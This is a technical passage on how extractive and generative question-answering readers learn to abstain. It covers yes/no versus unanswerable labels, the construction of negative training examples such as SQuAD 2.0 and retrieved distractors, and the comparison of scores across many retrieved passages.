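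IRRR nevertheless applies one threshold to both. If the threshold is 1, the span passes and the "yes" fails, which is a false abstention if the text supports "yes". Lowering the threshold to 0 allows the "yes", but it also makes unsupported answers more likely to pass. For example, the classifier might wrongly favor SPAN over NOANSWER by 0.4 on a passage that has no answer. If the start and end scores favor [CLS] by 2 and 1, the span's answerability falls to 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −1.1, and the reader abstains. A "yes" with the same mistaken lead has no span terms to lower its score, so it stays at 0.4 and the reader returns it.

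A high threshold is therefore likely to reject correct yes/no answers, while a low one is likely to let through unsupported answers. The mismatch also affects the choice between paragraphs, because IRRR picks the answer with the highest answerability score. A span scoring 2.5 in one paragraph would beat a "yes" scoring 0.4 in another, even on a yes/no question.

Qi and colleagues chose a likelihood ratio because it depends less on text length than a probability does, which makes a single threshold easier to set. The ratio doesn't remove the difference between answer types, though. Their main results combine all the answer types, so they don't show how much this difference matters in IRRR. It could matter most on their hardest questions, which need at least three Wikipedia pages, because 15% of a sample of those had yes/no answers.

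Developers at IBM treated the mismatch as a practical problem. In *GAAMA 2.0* (2022), McCarley, Bornea and colleagues combined a span reader with one classifier that separates yes/no questions from the rest and another that answers "yes" or "no". They added a "score normalizer" to help the system identify unanswerable questions. PrimeQA is an open-source toolkit with similar components. According to its *API Reference*, span scores may have different ranges for yes/no questions and other questions, so the toolkit puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its yes/no classifier has only those two labels, so abstention depends on the normalized span score.

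Setting a separate threshold for each answer type is simpler, but it needs enough examples of each type. If 1% of the 7,830 development questions in Natural Questions had yes/no answers, there would be only about 80 of them, which is few for choosing a threshold.

Yes/no questions can also have spans. Rosenthal and colleagues asked annotators to mark the sentences that supported "yes" or "no", and trained a reader to extract them as evidence. A separate classifier then answered the question from the surrounding paragraph. On questions from BoolQ, a yes/no dataset, training with the marked sentences raised the F1 for finding evidence from 25.7 to 31.9. The classifier reached 74.3 F1 when given the paragraph that the reader had found and 70.1 when given only the extracted evidence, compared with 63.0 for always answering "yes". The evidence is useful to show to a user, but the classifier does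 better with the whole paragraph.

Such a reader gives both kinds of question a span score. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the reader's confidence was highest, on average, when people judged the evidence relevant. They left it to later work to test whether the score could indicate how well the evidence supported the answer.

### "No" is different from "the text does not say"

The labels "no" and "no answer" are easy to confuse because in both cases the passage doesn't support what the question suggests. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022), in *Yes, No or IDK*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "Jane, who is a native of Los Angeles, married a lawyer from NYC."

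| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did Jane marry a lawyer? | Yes | The sentence states it |
| Was Jane born in France? | No | Being a native of Los Angeles rules it out |
| Did Jane marry in NYC? | I don't know | The lawyer is from New York, but the wedding could have been anywhere |

A "no" needs evidence against what the question suggests, while "I don't know" is right when the text leaves both possibilities open. A system that confuses the two could cause harm. If a leaflet doesn't mention pregnancy, it supports neither "yes" nor "no" as an answer to "Is this medicine safe during pregnancy?"

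The wording of a question can also change whether it is answerable. If a passage says that Jane was born outside France, "Where in France was Jane born?" has no correct span and an extractive reader should abstain, but "Was Jane born in France?" can be answered "no". Sulem and colleagues point out that rewording can turn an unanswerable span question into one whose answer is "no". This is a good reason to keep NO separate from NOANSWER. It may also justify leaving the [CLS] comparison out of IRRR's yes/no score, since a passage can support a firm "no" without containing a span that the reader should return.

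Passages rarely state a "no" outright. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) found little negation in the questions or passages of their *BoolQ* dataset. To answer "Is the sea snake the most venomous snake?", a reader has to infer "no" from a passage that names the inland taipan as the most venomous. If the passage said only that the sea snake is highly venomous, the reader should abstain.

A passage can sometimes support a "no" by leaving a fact out. For "Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team?", the passage says the daughter competed at the Olympic trials but doesn't say that she qualified. Clark and colleagues accept "no" because the passage would presumably have mentioned it if she had. They put 6.6% of the questions they analyzed in this category. This inference is reasonable when a text covers its subject thoroughly, but risky for a short passage from a retriever, because the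 missing fact might be in the next paragraph.

### How BoolQ hides the problem

BoolQ contains about 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph. Annotators could mark a question "not answerable" if the page lacked the information, but Clark and colleagues kept only the questions that received a "yes" or "no". A model trained on BoolQ therefore has two labels and no training examples that call for abstention, so it always gives an answer, as does a reader trained only on answerable span questions.

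The training answers are 62.31% "yes", so a system that always says "yes" gets about 62% right without reading anything. The best model in the original experiments reached 80.4%, compared with 90% for people. Neither figure measures how often the model would answer "yes" or "no" from a passage that doesn't answer the question. Clark and colleagues also found that "yes" was more common when the question's words appeared more often in the passage. The correlation was too weak to build a good classifier on, but learning to rely on it could still hurt a model, since retrievers tend to select passages that repeat the question's words.

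Examples of missing information also help models little on BoolQ. Clark and colleagues first trained some models on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. These three relations correspond closely to "yes", "no" and "I don't know". Removing the "neither" pairs lowered accuracy on BoolQ only from 75.6% to 74.8%, whereas removing the contradictions lowered it to 72.9%. The "neither" pairs might well have mattered more on a test that included unanswerable questions.

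The claim that every BoolQ question is answerable is doubtful. Rosenthal and colleagues gave annotators 2,378 of the questions with about 500 words of context and without the original answers, and the annotators marked 13% as unanswerable. One was "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", where the text discussed the games but didn't mention Australia. The context came from a different version of Wikipedia, which may explain some of these cases. Annotators also marked as unanswerable about 9% of the yes/no questions in TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset, although all of these questions were labeled "yes" or "no".

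Some questions need both "yes" and "no" as answers. One example is "Do you need to say check in chess?" According to the passage, players customarily announce check in informal games but rarely in formal competitions. A classifier with the labels "yes", "no" and "no answer" has no good label for this question, because the passage answers it, but the answer depends on the setting.

### Adding "I don't know" to BoolQ

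Sulem and colleagues added a "no answer" label to BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. They took half of the "yes" questions and half of the "no" questions and paired each with a different passage, choosing the one that shared the most nouns and verbs with the question. For example, they paired "Do they make a new Lombardi Trophy every year?" with a passage that says the winners of the Super Bowl receive the trophy each year, but not whether they receive a new one. They checked 200 of these pairs by hand and found that about 94% were unanswerable.

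In the resulting dataset, a third of the questions are labeled "I don't know". BERT-large got 72.9% of the original two-label development questions right, but only 33.6% of the three-label ones.

This result seems to reflect failed training more than the difficulty of the task. Always answering "I don't know" would score about 33%, and always answering "yes" would score about 41%, so BERT did worse than a system that ignored the text. Many of the new questions should also have been easy. In the development sample, one annotator judged 43% of the passages unrelated to their questions, and the other judged 63% unrelated. For example, a question about a season of a television series came with a passage about a football season.

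A test on another set of questions supports this. Sulem and colleagues built 999 questions from short texts about events, such as "has the loan been paid?" for a text that says only when the World Bank first offered the loan. The model scored 52.0%, and 52% of the questions had the label "I don't know", so it may have given that label to nearly every question.

Extra training on MultiNLI raised accuracy on the three-label development set to 43.3% at best, barely above always answering "yes". Training first on SQuAD 2.0, which has many unanswerable span questions, did not teach BERT when to withhold a "yes" or "no" in these experiments. Accuracy was only 35.3%, and the score on the event questions fell to 44.2%.

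Training in the opposite order worked much better. Sulem and colleagues trained BERT on the three-label questions and then on SQuAD 2.0, and its F1 was higher than after training on SQuAD 2.0 alone. The score rose from 62.4 to 76.9 on answerable span questions about events, from 20.8 to 42.4 on unanswerable questions whose text contained a name or date of the type the question asked for, and from 28.5 to 70.7 on unanswerable questions whose text did not. BERT had evidently learned something about missing answers from the three-label questions, even though its accuracy on the yes/no questions was so poor.

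## Which negative examples teach a reader to abstain?

A negative example is a question paired with a passage that doesn't answer it, like Sulem and colleagues' mismatched pairs. How negative examples are made strongly affects which unanswerable questions a reader learns to recognize. The table gives an invented example from each of five common sources. The answerable original pairs the question "When did the Forth Bridge open?" with the passage "The Prince of Wales opened the railway bridge on 4 March 1890."

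| Source | Question | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Another paragraph, picked by word overlap | Unchanged | "Work on the Forth Bridge began in 1882 and employed some 4,600 men at its peak." |
| Rule-based edit | When did the Tay Bridge open? | Unchanged |
| Question written to mislead | When did the Prince of Wales approve the bridge's design? | Unchanged |
| Empty window of a long document | Unchanged | A stretch of the bridge's Wikipedia page about its paint |
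| Passage returned by a retriever | Unchanged | A page about the neighbouring road bridge, which opened in 1964 |

### Overlapping paragraphs and edited questions

The easiest negatives to get come from text the developer already has. Clark and Gardner ranked the paragraphs of each article by TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones, so in an article about tigers, "subspecies" counts for more than "tiger". They kept the top four paragraphs for each SQuAD question and drew two of them on every pass through the training data. The highest-ranked paragraph with an answer was twice as likely to be drawn as any other, and the paragraphs without an answer served as negatives.

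Negatives of this kind are often too easy. An article has a limited number of paragraphs, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the ones picked by overlap were often not very relevant to the question. The paragraph also may not contain a plausible wrong answer. If the question asks for a date and the paragraph has none, a reader can abstain without checking what else the paragraph says. Levy and colleagues' sentences about people and their relationships had the same weakness, since 65% of the negatives contained no plausible answer.

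Another option is to keep the passage and edit the question. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote rules that replace names and numbers in the question with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. The passage stays relevant, and the original answer becomes a plausible wrong one. But the edits follow a few fixed patterns, which a reader can probably learn to spot.

### How crowdworkers wrote the questions in SQuAD 2.0

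Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, so that counting shared words wouldn't be enough to identify it as unanswerable. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, meaning a span of the type the question asks for. For "What company was founded in 1992?", the paragraph must mention some company.

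Crowdworkers earned $10.50 an hour writing unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0. Each worker received a whole article from the original SQuAD. For every paragraph, the worker wrote up to five questions that mentioned people, places or things in the paragraph but that it couldn't answer, then highlighted a plausible wrong answer to each. Workers also saw the paragraph's existing questions, to encourage them to write new ones that looked similar. In the tutorial's example, "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" becomes unanswerable when "the local government" replaces the agency's name.

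Some workers misunderstood the task and gave up early, so Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article. That left 53,775 unanswerable questions: 43,498 for training, 5,945 for development and 4,332 for testing. They sorted 100 of the development questions by type.

| Type | Share | What the text says | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | Which functions they have never outsourced |
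| Antonym | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let the rainforest spread | Whose extinction made rainforests decline |
| Entity swap | 21% | A sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report | The projection in the fourth report |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for some subscribers | What it gave away unconditionally |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, then came back | After which battle they left for good |
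| Other neutral | 24% | Researchers identified the bacterium behind the Black Death | Who discovered the bacterium |
| Answerable | 7% | The answer | The label is wrong |

Jia and Liang's rules can produce only entity swaps and antonyms, which make up 41% of the sample. In the "other neutral" questions, the text doesn't cover the point, and there may be no single word that shows that the question is unanswerable.

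To test whether the human effort was worthwhile, Rajpurkar and colleagues built two comparison datasets from the same articles, one with overlap negatives and one with rule-based negatives. They trained three readers on each kind of negative and tested them on the same kind. About half of the questions in each test were unanswerable. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Reader | Overlap negatives | Rule-based negatives | Human-written negatives |
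|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with a no-answer option | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| Clark and Gardner's reader | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| The same, with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best reader scored 15.4 points lower on the human-written questions than on the overlap negatives, even though it had trained on thousands of human-written ones. The rule-based edits kept the passage relevant but were still the easiest to detect, which suggests that the readers learned the patterns behind the edits.

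The planted wrong answers also misled the readers. When the readers answered an unanswerable question, 49% to 55% of their answers exactly matched the span that the crowdworker had highlighted. People made the same mistake, and 46% of their wrong answers matched the highlighted span.

People outscored the best systems on SQuAD 2.0 for about a year. BERT closed most of the gap before the end of 2018. When Alberti and colleagues described their Natural Questions reader in early 2019, the best systems were 2.5 points below the human score. By 31 May, a model described in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) was within 0.4% of it and ranked third on the leaderboard. ALBERT then passed the human score. The human score was not an especially high standard, since it came from a majority vote among about five crowdworkers who were told to spend a minute on each question.

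### Different training negatives, one test

Rajpurkar and colleagues changed the training and test questions together, so their experiment measures how hard each kind of negative is to detect, but not how well a reader trained on one kind handles another. Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023) tested this directly in *SCENE*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the answerable questions of the original SQuAD plus various kinds of negatives, and evaluated each version on the SQuAD 2.0 development set.

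| Training negatives | Unanswerable questions right (%) | F1 on answerable questions | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 91.5 | 45.7 |
| Random passages | 3.4 | 91.3 | 47.3 |
| Passages retrieved with BM25 | 43.1 | 85.5 | 64.2 |
| Retrieved passages and self-labeled edits | 62.2 | 81.4 | 71.8 |
| Human-written questions (SQuAD 2.0) | 81.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |

Random passages taught the reader almost nothing about misleading questions. Retrieved passages helped far more, even though both pair an unchanged question with the wrong text. The human-written negatives had the advantage of matching the test, so their lead is weaker evidence about unanswerable questions in general. On a separate set of questions about events, the reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 missed more of the unanswerable ones than the reader trained on retrieved passages.

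The self-labeled edits come from Fu and colleagues' own method, which hides some words of an answerable question and has another language model, BART, fill the gaps. In one case, BART added a second contestant, Audrina Patridge, to the question "What state is American Idol contestant Chris Daughtry from?", though the passage never mentions her. The reader in training then answers the new question, and its output becomes the label, whether that is a span or "no answer". A second model checks whether the old and new questions mean the same thing. If they do but the reader's answer has changed, the method discards the example. It also discards examples where the reader gives the same wrong answer to both questions.

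Some edited questions remain answerable, and keeping them in the training data seems to help. When Fu and colleagues kept only the edits labeled "no answer", the reader's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 62.2% to 59.0%. They suspect that if every edited question is unanswerable, the reader learns to detect the editing. The same may have happened with Jia and Liang's rules.

Every useful set of negatives also lowered scores on answerable questions, because a reader that can abstain will sometimes do so wrongly. Training on the human-written questions lowered F1 on answerable questions by 6.9 points and training on the retrieved passages lowered it by 6.0, although the reader trained on human-written questions recognized almost twice as many unanswerable ones. Using a threshold without any negatives worked poorly. Even when Fu and colleagues chose the threshold using the test data,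 the reader scored 40.2 on answerable questions.

Random passages can look like much better negatives on an easier test. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the three-label version of BoolQ, where Sulem and colleagues' BERT had failed. Many of the passages in that dataset are unrelated to their questions, much like the random negatives. RoBERTa recognized 78.4% of the "I don't know" questions when its only negatives were random passages, and 88.4% when it was trained on the real three-label data, which suggests that BERT's failure did come from its training.

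### Passages that look relevant

A retriever selects text because it resembles the question, so a reader in a working system rarely sees a random passage. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed that training on random negatives can prepare a reader poorly for retrieved text. They used Natural Questions to train T5, a Google language model that generates its answers, both to answer questions and to output "unanswerable" when a question was paired with a random passage.

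They then had ChatGPT write two kinds of test passage. One kind discussed the topic of the question without giving the answer, such as a passage for "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?" that contained praise for the performance but not the actor's name. The other kind mentioned the answer in an unrelated setting, such as Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin. The table shows how often the larger of their two T5 models correctly abstained.

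| Training negatives | Random passages | Passages about the question | Passages that mention the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 negatives | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The reader trained on random passages had apparently learned to check whether the passage was on the right subject. A test on random passages alone would not have revealed this.

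The near-perfect scores in the second row warrant some caution because all of the added SQuAD pairs and all of the ChatGPT passages were unanswerable. A reader that abstained whenever a passage didn't look like the answerable ones from Natural Questions would have done equally well. The comparison also measures only correct abstentions, so it doesn't show whether the extra negatives made the reader abstain on questions it could have answered.

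Abdumalikov and colleagues also tested a reader that had not been trained to abstain, using passages that discussed the question and then mentioned the correct answer without connecting the two. The reader copied that answer 70.7% of the time, and copied a wrong name put in the same place 60.2% of the time. Knowing the right answer from earlier training therefore seems to have made some difference, but the reader copied mostly because a possible answer appeared in the passage.

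More recent language models respond to negatives in a similar way. To stop their model from answering every unsupported question, Li and colleagues trained it on three versions of the evidence for each question. With $\ell$ as the negative log-probability of the target text, their loss is

$$L = \ell(g \mid C^{+}) + \ell(g \mid C^{\pm}) + 0.5\,\ell(a_0 \mid C^{0}) .$$

Here $g$ is the correct answer and $a_0$ is "Insufficient information". The context $C^{+}$ holds the supporting documents, $C^{\pm}$ adds distracting documents retrieved for the same question, and $C^{0}$ keeps only the distractors. Since the question is the same in all three contexts, the model can't decide from the question alone whether to abstain.

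After training on 2,147 of these triplets, the model answered none of the unsupported test questions, and its accuracy on supported questions was still 66%. Li and colleagues then replaced the distractors in $C^{0}$ with documents from other questions. That model answered 67% of the unsupported questions overall and 99% of those from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers it may often have memorized. When they trained only on the abstention term, the model abstained on every question.

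*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports correct refusals for 95% of legal questions paired with random passages, but describes passages from BM25 and neural retrievers as easy to confuse with real support.

Some developers go further and delete the passage, leaving only the question as the negative example. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with keeping the original passage. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, to predict whether a passage answered the question. Both conditions used the same questions, labels and answerable examples. They then adjusted both classifiers' scores using the same set of labeled examples with real passages.

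On SQuAD 2.0, the classifier trained on real passages did better than the one trained on blanks. We can compare them by AUROC, the probability that a random answerable question gets a higher score than a random unanswerable one. For Qwen, AUROC was 94.7% with real passages and 92.3% with blanks. For Gemma, it was 93.4% and 90.4%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold can't close the gap.

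With a simpler classifier on Gemma, however, blank passages gave slightly better probabilities on SQuAD. When Zhang and colleagues used the scores to accept or reject the models' answers, the real-passage classifiers, compared with the blank-passage ones, raised F1 by 4.0 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma but accepted more answers to unanswerable questions. Deleting a passage changes the input's length as well as its content, so the experiment can't show that the classifiers learned to notice a mismatch in meaning.

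### How many negatives should there be?

Long documents supply more negatives than a reader can use. Alberti and colleagues cut the Natural Questions pages into windows, and about 98% of the windows had no answer, because many pages had none and the rest had it in only a few windows. A reader that always predicted "no answer" would have been right for all but about 2% of them.

They therefore kept only one in 50 of the empty windows. Out of 1,000 windows, 980 would be empty and 20 would contain an answer, so this leaves about 20 of each. The full training set had roughly 500,000 windows, about half of them empty. Empty windows are then far less common in training than in use, which shifts the score at which the reader should start answering.

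Even after the cut, many of these negatives are probably easy, because a window from elsewhere on a long page may not contain anything of the type the question asks for. Alberti and colleagues also added markers to the text to show the reader which paragraph, table or list it was processing, since answers tend to appear near the top of a page. The markers help on Wikipedia, but they let the reader use a window's position as a clue to whether it holds an answer.

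Retrieved text can have the opposite imbalance. *GRACE* (2026), which trains language models to answer or abstain, describes retrieved sets in which most candidates contain key evidence. To correct this, it replaces the evidence passages with distractors in some examples. It keeps the number of passages and the order of the others, so the model can't infer from the input's length that evidence is missing. The distractors come from several retrievers, so some are closer to the question than others.

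### Negatives that contain the answer

A better retriever also introduces the risk of false negatives, which are passages labeled "no answer" that do answer the question. The training loss penalizes the reader for finding correct answers in these passages.

Qi and colleagues estimated that false negatives affected 26% of the SQuAD part of IRRR's training data and 9% of the HotpotQA part. One SQuAD question is "What team was the AFC champion?" The marked paragraph is about Super Bowl 50 and names the Denver Broncos. Two other paragraphs name the Cincinnati Bengals and the Buffalo Bills, who won the same title in other seasons. Each team is a reasonable answer to the question as written, but only the Broncos count as correct in the dataset.

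SQuAD is prone to this because its questions were meant to be read alongside a paragraph. Clark and Gardner labeled 500 of them by hand and found that 67.4% made sense without the paragraph, 22.6% needed the article's title, and 10% needed the paragraph itself. HotpotQA's questions usually combine facts from two pages, so a stray paragraph is probably less likely to answer one by accident.

In a random sample of question and paragraph pairs, Qi and colleagues found false negatives in 24% of their SQuAD training set, compared with 13% in the set used by an earlier system, the Graph Recurrent Retriever. They think the rate was higher because their method found better paragraphs. They also attribute IRRR's weaker results when trained on SQuAD alone to these false negatives. It scored 63.2 F1 on the open-domain version of SQuAD, compared with 68.9 when HotpotQA was added to the training data.

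Filtering helps only partly. Fu and colleagues rejected any retrieved passage that contained the text of the known answer. This would catch a second paragraph naming the Broncos, but it would miss the ones about the Bengals and the Bills. It would also miss a correct answer in different words, such as "the fourth of March" for "4 March". Similarly, the empty windows of Natural Questions may contain the answer, because a page may repeat a fact that the annotators marked in only one place.

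Human-written negatives should be mislabeled less often, since the writer checks the question against one particular paragraph, but 7 of the 100 sampled SQuAD 2.0 negatives were answerable. If that rate holds for the whole test set, a perfect reader would lose about 3.5 points of F1 for answering those questions correctly. The sample is small, though, and the true rate could easily be half or double 7%.

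### Passages with only part of the answer

All of the negatives so far treat a passage as either answering the question or not. But some questions need several facts, and a retriever may find one but miss the rest. Li and colleagues' model had learned to abstain when all of the support was missing, yet it answered 83% of questions when only one supporting document remained.

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, built negatives for this situation. They gave each question four contexts with increasing amounts of evidence. For "What is the population of Mark Twain's hometown?", the contexts might look like this:

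| Level | Context | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage about another author | Abstain |
| 1 | A passage saying that Twain grew up in Hannibal, Missouri | Abstain |
| 2 | The same passage, and one giving Hannibal's population | Answer |
| 3 | Both passages, and another about Hannibal | Answer |

They made 2,400 of these chains, 800 from each of three datasets whose questions need more than one fact, and trained a language model with three billion parameters on them. At each level $i$, the model has a score $s_i$, the log-probability of the start of the correct answer minus that of the abstention token. The score should be negative at levels 0 and 1 and positive at levels 2 and 3. Besides the ordinary loss for producing the right output, Sato and colleagues add a term for the step between levels 1 and 2:

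$$L_{\text{flip}} = \max(0,\, s_1 + m) + \max(0,\, m - s_2) ,$$

where $m$ is a margin. Suppose $m$ is 1, $s_1$ is −0.4 and $s_2$ is 0.3. Both scores have the right sign, but the loss is still 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and it reaches zero only when $s_1$ is −1 or lower and $s_2$ is 1 or higher. Three further terms push the scores down at levels 0 and 1, stop the score from falling when extra evidence arrives, and protect ordinary answerable questions.

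The main competing method used a simpler loss adapted from SEAL, an earlier method. It used the same four contexts but only trained the model to output a rejection token at levels 0 and 1 and the answer at levels 2 and 3. When generating text, it also used the probability of the rejection token to guide the search for an answer.

| Measure | Full method | Simpler baseline | Trained only on answers |
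|---|---|---|---|
| First positive score at level 2 | 80.7% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Abstains at levels 0 and 1 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Positive score at level 2 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Score holds up at level 3 | 71.9% | 90.4% | 65.8% |
| F1 on ordinary answerable questions | 58.4 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| Unsupported answers on separate unanswerable questions | 9.5% | 10.1% | 77.8% |

The full method was slightly more likely than the baseline to start answering at the right point, and it gave slightly fewer unsupported answers. The baseline was much steadier once the evidence was sufficient, and a little better on ordinary questions. The comparison used one model, one training run and automatic checks of the answers, so differences as small as 9.5% against 10.1% could be due to chance.

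Most of the improvement over training on answers alone therefore seems to come from including insufficient contexts, since the baseline had those too but none of the extra loss terms. Including them doesn't guarantee success, though. A third method, which learned to label each example "sure" or "unsure" before answering, used the same chains and found the right starting point only 41.2% of the time. For training a reader on questions that need several facts, the simpler loss with partial evidence among its negatives is the better first choice. Both the full method and the baseline still answered some unanswerable questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the passages often name the right people but lack a connecting fact. The full method answered 18.0% of these questions and the baseline 16.7%.

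## How are scores from many passages compared, and when should the search stop?

A reader in a working system may score the spans in 20 to 100 passages for one question, but the system returns only one answer. The simplest way to choose it is to run the reader on each passage separately and keep the span with the highest raw score, as DrQA did. This works only if a score of 5 means the same thing in every passage, which ordinary span training doesn't ensure.

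### Why raw scores have no common scale

Suppose the reader scores two passages about the Forth Bridge. In the passage about its opening, "4 March 1890" scores 2 and the next-best span scores 1. In the passage about its construction, "1882" scores 12 and the next-best span scores 11. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the top span gets a probability of 0.73 in both passages. If these were training passages and both top spans were correct, the loss would be 0.31 for each. Training therefore doesn't constrain the offset, which is the general level of the scores in a passage. A system that picks the highest raw score would return "1882", which scores 10 points more than "4 March 1890".

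Switching to probabilities would only produce a tie here. In other cases it could favor the wrong passage, because a lone date in an irrelevant passage may get a probability of 0.95 while the right date, surrounded by other dates, gets 0.6.

Clark and Gardner suspected that training only on paragraphs with answers added to the problem, by teaching the reader to give high scores to any text of the right type. One SQuAD question asks when the Members Debate is held in the Scottish Parliament, and the correct answer is "Immediately after Decision Time". Their reader gave a higher score to "1 March 1979", the date of a referendum in another paragraph. Putting all the scores on one scale wouldn't necessarily correct this, because a date looks more like the answer to a "when" question than the correct phrase does. The reader also has to be trained on paragraphs that don't contain the answer.

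### Shared normalization

Clark and Gardner's most successful remedy was to let the paragraphs for a question share one softmax. The reader still processes each paragraph on its own, but the probability that the answer starts at word $a$ of paragraph $p$ becomes

$$P(a, p) = \frac{\exp(s_{p,a})}{\sum_{q=1}^{m} \sum_{i} \exp(s_{q,i})} .$$

Here $s_{q,i}$ is the start score of word $i$ in paragraph $q$, and the sums run over every word of all $m$ paragraphs for the question. The formula for end positions has the same form.

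If we treat the four scores in the bridge example as start scores, the probability of "4 March 1890" falls from 0.73 to 0.00003, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 10.3. Training can now reduce the loss by lowering the scores in the passage about the building work. If those scores drop to −3 and −4, the probability of the correct date returns to 0.73. The second passage also serves as a negative example, so the method addresses both problems that Clark and Gardner identified.

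They compared shared normalization with three other ways of training on paragraphs without answers. The table gives each version's F1 on the original SQuAD, where the reader receives only the correct paragraph.

| Training method | What changes | F1 with the correct paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; every training paragraph has an answer | 80.8 |
| Shared normalization | The paragraphs share one softmax | 80.2 |
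| Merge | The paragraphs form one long text, with a marker between them | 80.3 |
| No-answer option | Each paragraph has an extra score, $z$ | 80.7 |
| Sigmoid | Each word gets its own start and end probabilities, without a softmax | 79.1 |

The ranking changed when the reader had to search a whole article. The ordinary reader got worse once it had more than two paragraphs to search. All four alternatives helped, but only shared normalization did not lose accuracy as the number of paragraphs grew large. It peaked at 72.4 F1 with 15 paragraphs, about 8 points below its score when given the correct paragraph. Much of that gap may be unavoidable, since about a tenth of SQuAD's questions make sense only when read with their own paragraph.

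On TriviaQA, even the ordinary reader improved as it read more paragraphs if every document contained the answer. It eventually got worse when the documents came from a web search and some lacked the answer, and shared normalization again did best there. Ho, Zhou and He (2021), in *When to Fold'em*, repeated part of the SQuAD experiment and also found that the ordinary reader did very poorly with more paragraphs, while shared normalization held up well.

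BERT readers still needed this training. In *Multi-passage BERT*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2019) split Wikipedia into 100-word passages and trained two versions of a BERT reader. One treated every passage as a separate example, with [CLS] as the target when the passage had no answer. The other used shared normalization. The two versions did equally well with a single passage. With more passages, the first version's F1 fell sharply, while the second's rose until about ten passages and then levelled off. Both improved when a separate model also rated the passages, with the first reaching 52.5 F1 and the second 59.0 on SQuAD questions answered from all of Wikipedia.

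The first version probably declined because each extra passage added another chance that it would give a wrong span a high probability, and its training never penalized it for ranking a wrong span in one passage above the right span in another. A free offset doesn't explain the decline, because the model ranked spans by their probabilities within each passage, which an offset can't change, and its training included passages without answers.

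Shared normalization has no "none of these" option. The probabilities sum to one over all the words in all the paragraphs, so some span ranks first even if no paragraph contains the answer. Adding 10 to every score in every paragraph for a question also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a top score of 12 on one question and 2 on another may correspond to the same probability. Raw scores are therefore a poor basis for a single threshold across questions.

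The no-answer option lets the reader abstain, but in Clark and Gardner's tests it was less effective than shared normalization at finding the right span among many paragraphs. Adding one "none of these" score to the shared softmax would be a natural way to combine the two methods. Clark and Gardner tested them only separately, and always included at least one paragraph with an answer when they trained with shared normalization.

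### Choosing a passage before choosing a span

Karpukhin and colleagues avoided comparing spans from different passages. Their BERT reader first gives each passage a selection probability, based on the passage's [CLS] vector $c_i$ and a learned vector $w$:

$$P_{\text{selected}}(i) = \frac{e^{w \cdot c_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{w \cdot c_j}} ,$$

where $k$ is the number of passages. Within each passage, the reader scores a span by multiplying its start and end probabilities. The system returns the best span from the passage with the highest selection probability, so an offset in one passage's span scores has no effect.

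For each training question, Karpukhin and colleagues drew one passage with the answer and 23 without it from the retriever's top 100. The loss trains the reader to select the passage with the answer and to find the correct span inside it. The 23 negatives affect only the selection, so the reader isn't trained to lower its span probabilities when a passage has no answer. Low span probabilities are therefore probably a weak sign that the answer is missing.

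The selection probabilities also sum to one, so the system always selects a passage and always returns a span.

On Natural Questions, the system's answers exactly matched the correct ones 41.5% of the time. Even the top 100 passages lacked the answer to about one question in seven, so at least that share of its answers was unsupported. The system scored highest when it read 50 passages, but only 0.7 points lower when it read 10.

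### The multiple-passage problem

A reader that can abstain on each passage faces another difficulty. Suppose that it gives an unsupported answer on 10% of passages without an answer, and that a question has 20 such passages. If the errors are independent, the chance that the reader abstains on all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The chance of at least one unsupported answer is therefore

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{20} = 0.88 .$$

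The table shows how quickly this chance grows.

| Error rate per passage | 1 passage | 5 passages | 20 passages | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The reader that Fu and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0 answered 18% of that dataset's unanswerable questions, so assuming a 10% error rate is not especially pessimistic. But crowdworkers wrote those questions to mislead, and many retrieved passages are probably easier to reject.

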